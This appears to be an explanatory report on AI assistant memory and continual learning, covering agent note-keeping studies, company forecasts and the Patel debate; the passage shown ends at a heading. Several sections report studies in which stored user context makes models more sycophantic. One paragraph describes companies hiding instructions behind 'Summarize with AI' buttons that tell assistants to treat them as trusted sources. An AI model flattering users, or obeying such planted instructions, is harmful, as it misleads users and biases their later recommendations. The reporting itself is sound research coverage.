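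A lesson that helps with one type of task can also do harm when applied to another. "Always ask for confirmation" may be excellent advice for refunds but a nuisance for questions about opening hours. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that a rule which improved results when the software supplied it only for the right type of task could make results worse when supplied for every task. The software therefore has to recognise the type of task, which is harder for unfamiliar work.

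Lessons from one user's work may not help an agent much when it starts working for another. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave the notes an agent had built up for one user to an agent working for a second user. When the agent could keep revising the notes, it did about as well as one that had started with none. This test covered a single pair of users, whom the researchers chose because their tasks overlapped so little.

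An agent can practise before it has any users. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), an agent makes up its own tasks and writes notes from them. This raised its scores on three benchmarks by 15.9, 10.0 and 4.3 points over the same agent without notes. On the first benchmark, a stronger model that already scored 80.6% gained only 3.0 to 8.3 points. *DAEDALUS* also reports that three other note-keeping methods, including ReasoningBank, sometimes did worse than having no memory.

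### Getting there sooner

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on machine learning research. Each agent worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use, usually with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, code and results from problem to problem, while another started each problem with an empty workspace.

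The main measure rewards an agent for finding good solutions early:

*U* = (1/*B*) ∫₀ᴮ *b*(*t*) d*t*

*B* is the time allowed, and *b*(*t*) is the score, from 0 to 1, of the best solution the agent has found by time *t*. Suppose two agents have 30 minutes each, and both score 0 until they find a solution that scores 0.8, which neither improves on. If the first agent finds its solution after 3 minutes, its *U* is 0.8 × 27/30 = 0.72. If the second takes 12 minutes, its *U* is 0.8 × 18/30 = 0.48. The first agent's *U* is 0.24 higher, although the two solutions are equally good.

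The results were similar to this example. All five agents did better on *U* when they kept their past work, with gains from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with past work led the copies that had started fresh by an average of 24.0 points. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points and only two of the five were still ahead. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol finished slightly behind their fresh copies.

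Kimi K3 reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner when it had its past work, which would matter to someone paying by the hour. But it could have saved that time by reusing old code, which doesn't require a better understanding of the problem.

To separate the two, Qin and colleagues also compared agents with relevant notes, with notes shuffled so that they no longer matched the task, and with no notes. Relevant notes changed where agents started and what they tried, but did not consistently improve the final result. The artificial problems designed to share a hidden structure gave a more hopeful result. On these, four of the five agents had a larger advantage on later tasks than on the first, as one would expect if useful experience was building up. Most of these comparisons come from a single run of each agent, so small differences are weak evidence.

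### When memory makes answers worse

Extra context can also make an answer worse. A common problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this using chats that 38 students had with a research chatbot over two weeks. Models received summaries of those chats, then responded to accounts of personal conflicts in which the person telling the story might be at fault.

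With a summary of the user in the context window, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of siding with the storyteller rose by 45%, Claude Sonnet 4's by 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini's by 16%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the problem seems avoidable. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even when the window contained artificial chats unrelated to the user, which suggests that some of the effect comes simply from having a long conversation there.

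In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked for irrelevant personalisation. They gave 18 models short lists of memories and questions that should have been answered without using those memories. For example, memories about somebody's education might affect an answer about their health. The median model failed on 53% of these cases, and on 97% of a second set designed to provoke sycophancy.

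These figures are much higher than a user would see in ordinary chats, because the researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if at least one of three replies was bad. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of the irrelevant memories, while one version of Qwen3 failed on 91%. Companies have since replaced many of these models.

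Personal context can also make advice narrower. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 100 open-ended questions on behalf of 50 invented people, and checked how many useful suggestions each reply left out. User profiles and retrieved memories worsened the scores for narrowness by an average of 41.7%, those for irrelevant personalisation by 45.9% and those for sycophancy by 61.7%. The result for narrowness is consistent with the coffee-shop itinerary that Google gave as an example of "tunnel vision" in Gemini.

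Supplying fewer memories reduces some failures but increases others. In one experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues had software pass on only the memories whose meaning closely matched the question. With the strictest setting, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed to use a *helpful* memory 97% of the time, up from 20%. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that more sophisticated memory systems tended to over-personalise more, so they aren't an obvious solution either.

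Stored conversations can preserve corrections too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested memory systems on chats in which a user had a mistaken belief. With one system, Zep, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 24.8% when the assistant had been supportive in the original chat and 15.7% when it had pushed back. The rate fell further when the user had admitted the mistake. An assistant that challenges a user may therefore be more honest with them in later conversations.

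Other people can also try to influence what an assistant remembers. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Microsoft researchers found that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A person who clicked once for a summary might get biased recommendations in later chats without knowing why.

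### Learning by changing the weights

None of these experiments on notes changed the model's weights. Tablan and colleagues list several reasons why organisations avoid updating weights while a model is in use. The organisation needs training equipment, it has to repeat its evaluations and safety checks after each update, and the model may lose old skills as it gains new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

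A short calculation shows how it happens. Let *N*(*w*) be the model's error on a new task and *O*(*w*) its error on an old one. Training on the new task changes the weights to *w*′ = *w* − *η*∇*N*(*w*). For a small step, the error on the old task becomes approximately

*O*(*w*′) ≈ *O*(*w*) − *η* ∇*O*(*w*) · ∇*N*(*w*)

The last term is a product that compares the changes the two tasks call for. When the changes are similar, the product is positive and the model gets better at both tasks, but when they conflict, it is negative and the error on the old task rises. Nothing in the update prevents this, so a common remedy is to mix in old examples. But this makes each update slower and more expensive, and nobody can include an example of everything the model knows.

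Notes can cause a milder version of this problem, as the agent with the useless API advice showed. But deleting the notes would have fixed that agent, because its original skills were still in the weights. Undoing a change to the weights means going back to an earlier copy of the model and losing anything useful it has learned since.

Some researchers are trying to make it practical to update a model's weights during use. In test-time training, a model trains briefly on the material it is given, such as a long document or a few examples of a puzzle, before it answers. Many versions discard the changes afterwards, which protects old skills but means the model can't use what it learned on the next task. Google's 2025 research approach, Nested Learning, lets different parts of a model change at different speeds, so that some can absorb new information quickly while others preserve older knowledge.

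OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention updating model weights for individual users in their descriptions of memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They keep many details of their systems private, so a major assistant could have been doing this by December 2026, but the memory launches are not evidence that one was.

In mid-2026, Khemani described ChatGPT's cycle of chats and profile updates as a form of continual learning outside the weights, and treated updating the weights for each person as an open question. Part of the difficulty is that a business can spread the cost of training a model across all its employees or customers, while one person would have to bear the full cost of a personal model.

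## What did company leaders and reviewers say the launches meant?

Company leaders mostly presented memory as a way for an assistant to know its user, and said much less about the assistant learning to do a job. Reviewers were more divided, partly because people kept conflating three claims: that memory makes the product more useful, that it makes users less likely to switch to a rival, and that it gives AI a new ability.

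If ChatGPT remembers that a user is planning a June wedding for 80 guests, the user doesn't have to explain this again when asking about caterers. The user may also be less inclined to try Gemini, where they would have to start over. But memory could have both effects without ChatGPT getting any better at planning weddings.

### How the leaders' forecasts turned out

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made most of the dated forecasts.

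| When | Who | Forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Near-infinite memory, perhaps from 2025 | Storage grew, but recall was still patchy |
| Apr 2025 | Altman | AI that gets to know people over their lives | Too early to tell |
| May 2025 | Josh Woodward, Google | Gemini using past chats, then other Google services | Mostly met |
| Aug 2025 | Altman | A shorter wait for GPT-6 than for GPT-5 | Met |
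| Aug 2025 | Altman | A GPT-6 that adapts to its users | Partly met, mostly by a separate update |
| Oct 2025 | Mike Krieger, Anthropic | Claude understanding a user's whole work context (no date) | Partly met |
| Dec 2025 | Altman | Memory of every detail of a user's life, as an aim for 2026 | Not met |
| June 2026 | Altman | AI always running in the background, "very soon" | Partly met, for some subscribers |
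| Aug 2026 | Altman | A useful assistant that follows screens, meetings and calls, within six months | Not due until about February 2027 |

On the day of the April 2025 launch, Altman called chat history reference "a surprisingly great feature" in a post that Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025) reproduced. He wrote that it pointed to "ai systems that get to know you over your life" and become extremely useful. His claim is more about how useful future systems might be than about the feature itself. Nobody can check it yet, since ChatGPT was only four years old in December 2026.

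Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called memory "clearly an inflection point" in late 2024 and expected it to encourage people to put more time into AI. His claim is about both usefulness and keeping users, and his company sells an assistant. Whether near-infinite memory arrived depends on what counts as memory. From April 2025, OpenAI set no storage limit on the chats ChatGPT could reference, but the model probably read only a few pages drawn from them. In November 2025, Suleyman was still talking about agents that can remember everything, according to notes on a podcast interview in The Singju Post (2025).

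### Was GPT-6 the model with memory?

Altman's best-known remark on the subject, "People want memory", came in August 2025, days after the troubled launch of GPT-5. CNBC's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025) reported that the next model would adapt to its users, and that Altman saw memory as the key to making ChatGPT personal. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6 after the rocky rollout* presented his remarks as an attempt to change the subject. Futurism was harsher, treating them as more hype from someone known for it.

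The timing was convenient, but Altman also told the reporters that models had "already saturated the chat use case" and would not get much better at it. If that was right, knowing more about the user was one of the few ways left to improve an ordinary chat. That is a sensible product reason for OpenAI to work on memory, but it doesn't suggest that the models were learning in a new way.

Altman was right about the schedule. GPT-6 Astra arrived on 3 September 2026, about 13 months after GPT-5, whereas GPT-5 came nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. He was less accurate about what the model would offer. The announcement, quoted at length in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, leads with computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity and science.

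OpenAI had already made its big improvement to ChatGPT's memory in June, three months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new kind of memory, but for Codex, the coding agent. When a long session filled the context window, Codex used to compress the earlier work into a summary, which could omit why a particular fix had failed. Astra can keep notes as it goes and search earlier parts of the session. That should help it finish a long job, but it has little to do with remembering the user's habits or tone of voice.

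Someone who stopped using ChatGPT in August 2025 and returned in September 2026 would probably have found the more personal assistant Altman described. They might well have attributed the difference to GPT-6, though the June rebuild had changed *m* before the new model replaced *w*.

### "Infinite, perfect memory"

The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025) quotes Altman as saying on the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025 that no human has "infinite, perfect memory" and that AI is "definitely gonna be able to do that". According to the article, OpenAI was working towards this in 2026.

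OpenAI missed that aim, since in its own tests the rebuilt memory still failed about one in six questions that needed a fact about the user. Missing an aim is not the same as making a false prediction, and Altman did not exaggerate what existed at the time. He called current memory "very crude, very early", and The Daily AI Show's *AI Memory Is Still in Its GPT 2 Era* (2025) discussed his comparison with GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote fluently but often made little sense. His description was much more modest than what he had written about the same feature eight months earlier, that "it can now reference all your past conversations".

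Altman had described his ideal in more technical terms in May 2025, at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025) summarises it as a service that remembers "your entire life's context". *Altman要GPT讀懂你的人生* (林, 2026), a review of Altman's interviews, explains that a small reasoning model would read a trillion tokens containing a person's conversations, books and emails. Altman said at the time that this was not yet possible.

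A trillion tokens is a million times the largest context window that Google's subscribers had in early 2025. At Google's rate of about 1,500 pages per million tokens, that is 1.5 billion pages, or roughly 50,000 a day for 80 years. Nobody reads or writes that much, although recordings and video would use up tokens faster. The number seems meant to convey that the model should never have to leave anything out.

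Context windows have since improved, though on a far smaller scale. OpenAI tested whether its models could find the right one of eight similar passages in texts of about 500,000 to 1 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So newer models make better use of long texts, which is progress towards Altman's ideal.

As 林 points out, even the ideal version Altman described would not retrain the weights for each person. It would have an enormous memory (*m*) of a trillion tokens and fixed weights (*w*), so if it is ever built, people could still disagree about whether it learns.

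### An assistant that is always running

On 1 June 2026, three days before the rebuilt memory launched, Altman said in an interview that "very soon" an AI would be running in the background all the time, "aware of all your context" (CNBC, 2026). For his own job, he imagined an AI that read every document and Slack message at OpenAI and pointed out connections he had missed.

Altman may have been right, but he had an obvious interest in saying this, because an assistant that reads everything all day would need a lot of data-centre capacity. The interviewer had just asked whether the $45 billion to $50 billion going into the site would earn a return, and Altman replied that in such a world everybody would want far more AI infrastructure than people expected.

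Less than four months later, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations. They matched the forecast about running in the background, at least for Pro and Business Premium subscribers. By December, no OpenAI product was aware of *all* a user's context. In another interview that June, reported by The Decoder, Altman named "constantly running proactive AI" as the thing to prepare for over the next year, so this forecast extends to mid-2027.

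In August, Altman told Cory Levy, who runs a programme for young founders, that a future ChatGPT could watch a user's screen and sit in on meetings and calls. Asked when it might become useful, he said "sometime in the next six months", according to the Free Press Journal. As the claim spread, it became a promise that ChatGPT would understand people's whole lives within half a year. 林 looked for that promise in Altman's interviews with CNBC, Sequoia and the podcast Hard Fork, and didn't find it. Both articles can be right, because estimating when a work assistant might become useful is a much smaller claim than that promise. OpenAI's Computer History, which logs activity in apps the user selects, was an early, narrower version of the assistant Altman described.

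### What Google and Anthropic promised

Woodward's forecast was the most accurate, probably because he ran the product and the forecast was a plan for it. 9to5Google's *Google wants Gemini to be your ‘personal, proactive, and powerful’ assistant* reported in May 2025 that Gemini would start with past chats and later add Gmail, Photos, Calendar, Search and YouTube. Eight months later, Personal Intelligence connected Gemini to most of these for paying subscribers in the United States.

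Google's descriptions were harder to live up to. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025) quotes the company describing an assistant that "learns and truly understands you". The following January, Google warned that Gemini could misread people, as with the parent in the golf photos. At that launch, Woodward said the best assistants "know you and help you navigate" the world. This was a claim about usefulness, and the licence plate story gave at least one example of it.

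In a statement for the October 2025 launch, Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, said the company was "building toward Claude understanding your complete work context and adapting automatically" (Axios, *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features*). Claude has since begun to revise its notes without being asked, and its chats and Cowork now share them. But Cowork still does not use memory when it runs on the user's own computer, so the context is incomplete even within Anthropic's products.

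### Does memory stop people switching?

Alex Kantrowitz, who interviewed Altman for the December podcast, thought the business effect might matter most. In *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future* (2025), he wrote that the cost of leaving ChatGPT "could be extremely high" if the memory plan worked. In a second version of the article, *I Spoke With Sam Altman* (2025), he called memory OpenAI's "real moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy.

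Altman seems to agree that people stay with an assistant once they have invested in it. A newsletter summary of the interview, The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, has him comparing ChatGPT to toothpaste, which people choose once and then keep buying. (People keep buying the same toothpaste even though it remembers nothing about them, so habit may explain some of this loyalty.)

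There was little sign in 2025 that memory protected ChatGPT from competitors. The Independent reported that ChatGPT had roughly 71% of the AI app market in December, down from 87% a year earlier, while Google's share had risen from about 5% to more than 15%. ChatGPT had gained its wider memory in the middle of that period. These figures don't establish whether memory helped keep users, since many of Gemini's users may have been new to chatbots, and ChatGPT might have lost more ground without memory. Measuring the effect would require comparing how often similar users leave with memory on and off. OpenAI could do this, but its memory announcements contain no such figures.

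The rivals have also made switching easier. When Claude's memory reached individual subscribers in October 2025, Axios judged that exporting data from a chatbot was about as difficult as getting it out of Facebook. By March 2026, both Anthropic and Google had tools that helped new users bring their memories from other chatbots. A stored profile is only text, so it does little to keep users from switching if they can copy it.

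Connected accounts may be a stronger source of lock-in. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini can give it ten years of Gmail on the first day, but someone who moves the other way depends on a connection that Google controls. If memory does lock people in, Google may benefit more than OpenAI.

### Reviewers who wanted a clean start

Despite the unwanted sign in his dog picture, Willison thought the April 2025 launch made a "huge difference" to how ChatGPT worked. But he objected to losing control of the context. Getting good results from a language model depends on choosing the text it is given, and ChatGPT was now adding pages that he had not chosen. He did not want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his serious work.

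The feature also spoiled one of Willison's experiments. He gave ChatGPT an ambiguous photograph of his neighbourhood to see whether OpenAI's o3 model could work out where he had taken it. He then realised that his earlier chats revealed to the model that he was in Half Moon Bay, so he had to start again.

Anyone judging AI progress by trying out new models could make the same mistake. Someone who uses their own account to ask a model to guess their location, occupation or taste in novels may be impressed by an answer that was already in the notes. Formal benchmarks mostly avoid this, since researchers don't usually run them through an account full of old chats.

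Willison wanted OpenAI to keep memory but offer a version limited to a single project, so that ChatGPT could play a woodworking teacher and remember past lessons without those lessons affecting other chats. OpenAI released almost exactly that in August 2025. Willison also noted that the new ChatGPT worked more like many people already assumed chatbots did.

A user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), called the feature "very minor" and asked whether it was just retrieval over old chats. Later evidence suggests that ChatGPT mostly used a prewritten profile, so the guess about retrieval was probably wrong. The user was right about the more important point, that the software was giving an unchanged model more text. Like Willison, this user relied on new chats to get away from failed attempts, and kept memory off.

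### Reactions to the June 2026 rebuild

People argued about control again when OpenAI replaced its list of notes with a profile written in the background. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) warned in its headline of a limited audit trail and added that deleting a chat does not erase the memories ChatGPT has derived from it. The developer Manton Reece (2026) pointed out on launch day that "Claude has dreams too", and found memory more transparent in Codex and OpenClaw, two agents that keep it in plain text files.

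The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 was far more excited. Its article *ChatGPT记忆大升级，十亿人免费用* (2026) told readers that ChatGPT's "dreams" were completely transparent to them, which is wrong, because OpenAI says the summary page can leave things out. It also called memory the first piece of the puzzle of artificial superintelligence, and compared dreaming to how a sleeping brain sorts through the day. The comparison fits the timing, but sleep is thought to change the connections in the brain itself, while OpenAI's process rewrites a text that the model reads later.

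That article was unusual in stating the claim about a missing ability outright. The commentator Andrew Curran wrote the same month that "Real memory changes a lot of things", which fits any of the three claims. The word "real" suggests that something had been missing, but a person could agree with the sentence just because they were tired of repeating themselves. Axios had earlier compared chatbots without memory to "brilliant interns who forget everything once the meeting ends". The comparison describes the inconvenience well, but an intern also has to learn the job, which takes more than remembering meetings.

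The Independent's article opens by presenting perfect memory as the next breakthrough on the way to superhuman AI, but the remarks it quotes from Altman on memory are about a better personal assistant. In the interview at the data centre, Altman said that models did not handle long, complex tasks "well at all", which suggests he did not think memory had supplied that ability. OpenAI made its boldest statement at the launch of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, when its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

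The clearest denial that continual learning had been solved came from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. About a week after Google announced its Personal Intelligence memory feature, he told Kantrowitz that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". In the same interview, which CMSWire also published, he named better memory among the areas where AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) presents these as work still ahead for his team. As the head of a research laboratory, Hassabis has some interest in saying that more research is needed, but Google would have gained more that week from a claim that Gemini could already learn.

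## Do memory features answer the argument that AI cannot learn on the job?

Hassabis was commenting on a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, had done much to start. On 2 June 2025, less than two months after ChatGPT began using past chats, Patel published an essay arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back for years. Memory features address one of his complaints, that a model forgets a user's preferences when a session ends. They do much less to address his main complaint, that the model never becomes more skilled. His critics mostly expect long context windows, good notes and regular retraining to make up for that limitation.

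### Stuck at five out of ten

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours trying to build small language model tools for his podcast. The tools were meant to tidy up automatic transcripts, find clips worth posting and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model well. He rated the results 5 out of 10.

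A new human editor might start at five too, but Patel's editors became extremely good by noticing small things about what the audience liked, and nobody had to design a training course for each part of their work. With a model, he could only keep rewording the instructions. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice.

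Models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its early suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, it could make good suggestions for the next one. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

This was no longer quite true of ChatGPT. If a paying subscriber had held the same session there, a line about their writing style might have appeared in their profile a few weeks later. But that line would be a poor replacement for the session itself, where the model could compare its own rejected paragraphs with Patel's versions.

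Patel does not mention ChatGPT's memory in the essay. The closest feature he discusses is Claude Code's ability to compress a long session into a summary. He had seen Claude Code undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out why the optimisation was made.

The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken told Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on each task to automate white-collar jobs within five years. Patel concluded instead that AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment in that case.

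### The saxophone lesson

A child learns the saxophone by blowing into one, listening and adjusting. Patel asks readers to imagine instead that a student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the instructions for a third. Patel thinks this would never work, however good the instructions became.

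Each student is like a new chat, which starts with the same weights and some text about earlier attempts. Let *Q* be the quality of a piece of work, and let *w*′ be the weights of a model that has practised the job. Patel's claim is then that, for many jobs,

*Q*(*f*(*w*, *x*, *m*)) < *Q*(*f*(*w*′, *x*))

for *every* text *m* that anyone could write. That is a strong claim. It is convincing for the saxophone, because reading doesn't train anybody's fingers. For office work, it depends on what the model is missing.

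Patel's analogy works well for a model that lacks a skill, but not for one that has the skill and lacks information about the workplace. A professional saxophonist joining a band for one night would play better after reading in the bandleader's notes that the band skips the second repeat and the drummer rushes the ending, because the saxophonist can already play and only needs to know about this band.

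Memory features mostly supply that second kind of help, such as a September deadline or a team's definition of a metric. Patel's editing probably needs both kinds. He could write down "cut the sponsor's message", but it is harder to write down how to tell which anecdote will keep an audience interested.

Experiments with agents that keep notes leave the question open. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) improved a model's results on a range of tasks by letting it store strategies and pieces of code, without changing its weights. However, Qin and colleagues found that notes helped agents reach a working solution sooner but did not consistently improve the final solution.

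### Even odds for 2028 and 2032

Patel said he would take a 50/50 bet on 2028 for an AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and send the form to the tax authority. He would take the same bet on 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

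The tax forecast has little to do with memory. Patel doubted that it would come true sooner because training is slow when a model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did a task correctly. He also argued that there was far less recorded computer use than text to train on, and that even simple-looking research ideas had taken years to work. A memory feature could help with part of the tax work, since Gemini can already search a user's email for a receipt.

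Memory matters more to the 2032 forecast. Patel saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models, but he pointed out that GPT-1 was only seven years old and that another seven years was a long time. He also expected plenty of warning, because companies would release a "broken early version" before anything that learned like a person.

He thought the consequences would be enormous because copies of an AI could pool what they learned, so one system could in effect learn every job at once. ChatGPT's memory doesn't pool learning this way, since each user's notes serve only that user. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature for developers' agents is a little closer, because it turns lessons from several agents' sessions into shared notes.

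### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on AI news, responded to the essay passage by passage in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). He agreed that continual learning was unsolved, but thought it mattered less and would be easier to work around than Patel believed.

| Patel's point | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|
| Today's models would not transform the economy without continual learning | People would build their work around what the models can do |
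| Nobody can learn the saxophone from notes | The notes can be millions of tokens long and come with software tools, and the same student can return in the same state any number of times |
| A model loses the style it picked up during a session | Start each session with a set of well-chosen examples |
| Claude Code undoes an optimisation when the summary omits the reason | Put the reason in a comment in the code |
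| The tools stay at 5 out of 10 | Use memory, small additions to the weights and occasional fine-tuning |
| Long computer tasks are hard to train on | Split them into short steps that someone can check |

The code comment is a particularly good idea, though Mowshowitz did not yet know whether it worked. Claude Code would read the comment whenever it was about to change that code, so it would not need a search to find the note at the right moment.

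Mowshowitz also said that with enough work he could write a program to make a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. That concedes part of Patel's point, since the skill would be in the program rather than the language model. An employer might not care where the skill is. If an assistant writes a script that produces the monthly report correctly, the office has a lasting benefit even though *w* has not changed.

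Mowshowitz also thought Patel was comparing a hundred hours of tinkering with the much bigger investment made in training people. Many employees are not profitable for years, and an American doctor needs a degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency. He cited an estimate from Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two they work, and that a little less than half of that learning happens on the job. The estimate is a guess, but it seems plausible. If companies invested as much in training an AI for one role, they might get much better results.

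However, human employees do much of this learning themselves. Most of Mowshowitz's fixes need a person to notice what is worth keeping, choose the examples or write the comment. ChatGPT's dreaming and Claude's topic entries automatically pick out some of what to keep. So far, though, most published examples of what they save are facts about the user, and few are lessons about doing the work better.

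Mowshowitz was inclined to bet against Patel on both dates, presumably because he expected both abilities sooner.

### Learning from a few corrections

Mowshowitz's post also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agreed with much of Patel's essay and had a similar estimate, around 2032, of when AI would start causing drastic change. But Greenblatt thought models were just worse than people at learning on the job, rather than missing some special human method. In his view, they judged their own work less reliably and had poor sample efficiency, meaning they learned less from each example.

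Suppose OpenAI began updating ChatGPT's weights for each user. A manager tells ChatGPT once to put the figures first in a sales report, and OpenAI trains the model for one step on that instruction. A small step will hardly change the model, while a large one may make it start putting figures first everywhere. A human assistant would usually need to hear the instruction only once and would know roughly where it applied.

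So storing the lesson in the weights would not be enough to give Patel his video editor. The model would also have to learn more from each correction, which is a good reason to think data efficiency matters more than memory.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related point in November 2025 when he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post, reports that he thinks companies mainly made systems bigger from 2020 to 2025, and that he expects new research ideas to matter more from 2026.

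If Sutskever is right, better storage won't solve the problem. Gemini had a correct record of a birthday present but wrongly inferred from it that the buyer liked heavy metal. Training on that inference would have made the mistake harder to remove.

Stored text does have an advantage in data efficiency, because a single line can change the very next reply. Patel gave some figures on this when he interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, for Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away* in October 2025. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that comes to

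(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits

of storage for each token in the training data. When the model reads text in its context window, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, which Patel put at 35 million times as much.

Karpathy compared what a model knows from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. A model can roughly summarise a book it saw in training, but it answers questions much better with the relevant chapter in its context window. A licence plate number is therefore better supplied as text in the context window than learned through training. Text may be worse for conveying an editor's sense of timing, which has to come from patterns across hundreds of examples.

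### What Karpathy thought was missing

Karpathy expected it to take about a decade before agents could work like an employee or intern. Among other things, he said, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." This seems odd, since ChatGPT users had been able to do that for more than a year.

He knew about ChatGPT's memory feature. In a June 2025 post reproduced by Latent Space, he had compared language models to a coworker who can't form new long-term memories. He called the feature the first attempt he had seen to reduce the problem, and "a primordial crappy implementation of what could be". He evidently did not think saving notes was enough for a model to remember as a colleague would.

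In the October interview, he said that people build up a context window during the day and that the brain distils some of it into its weights while they sleep. Language models, he said, had no such stage. He imagined one in which a model would review what had happened, write practice material about it and train on that material, perhaps changing a small set of weights for each person.

OpenAI's dreaming does only the first part of this, since it ends with a written profile and no training.

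Karpathy was open to models learning outside their weights. ChatGPT's memory feature had led him to suggest a new approach, which he tentatively called "system prompt learning", in which a model would learn by changing its instructions. He seems to have considered the memory feature a poor implementation of a good idea.

Mowshowitz thought a decade "seems like an eternity". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he wrote that missing context and trouble with particular tasks were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence, especially outside coding. He expected that people could solve much of this quickly if they put in the work.

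### Patel's second essay

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this was a waste of money if models would soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't.

Patel considered two replies. The first was that this training would produce an AI researcher, which would then invent continual learning. He found it very hard to believe that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. The second was that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but argued that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company.

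Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because it would not be worth building a training system for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task.

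A memory feature might help the biologist by storing a note that this laboratory's stain makes the cells look pale. A dozen labelled pictures in the context window might help too. Whether these would be enough depends on how well the model can already read such images. They would cost less than a training system, so they are worth testing properly before anyone concludes that the job needs new weights.

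Patel now expected continual learning to arrive gradually, as models' ability to learn from examples in the context window had. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that this ability could be powerful, and researchers were still improving it. He thought AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they *called* continual learning and that would count as real progress. Matching people might take another 5 to 10 years, which puts it between 2030 and 2035, a range that includes his 2032 date.

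If progress is that gradual, it could be hard to tell an early form of continual learning from a good memory feature. Patel's own view of notes had not softened by August 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeated the saxophone argument and said that AIs could not do whole jobs as competently as people if they had to "just write Markdown files from session to session". (Markdown is a simple format for text files.)

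### Amodei's case for long context

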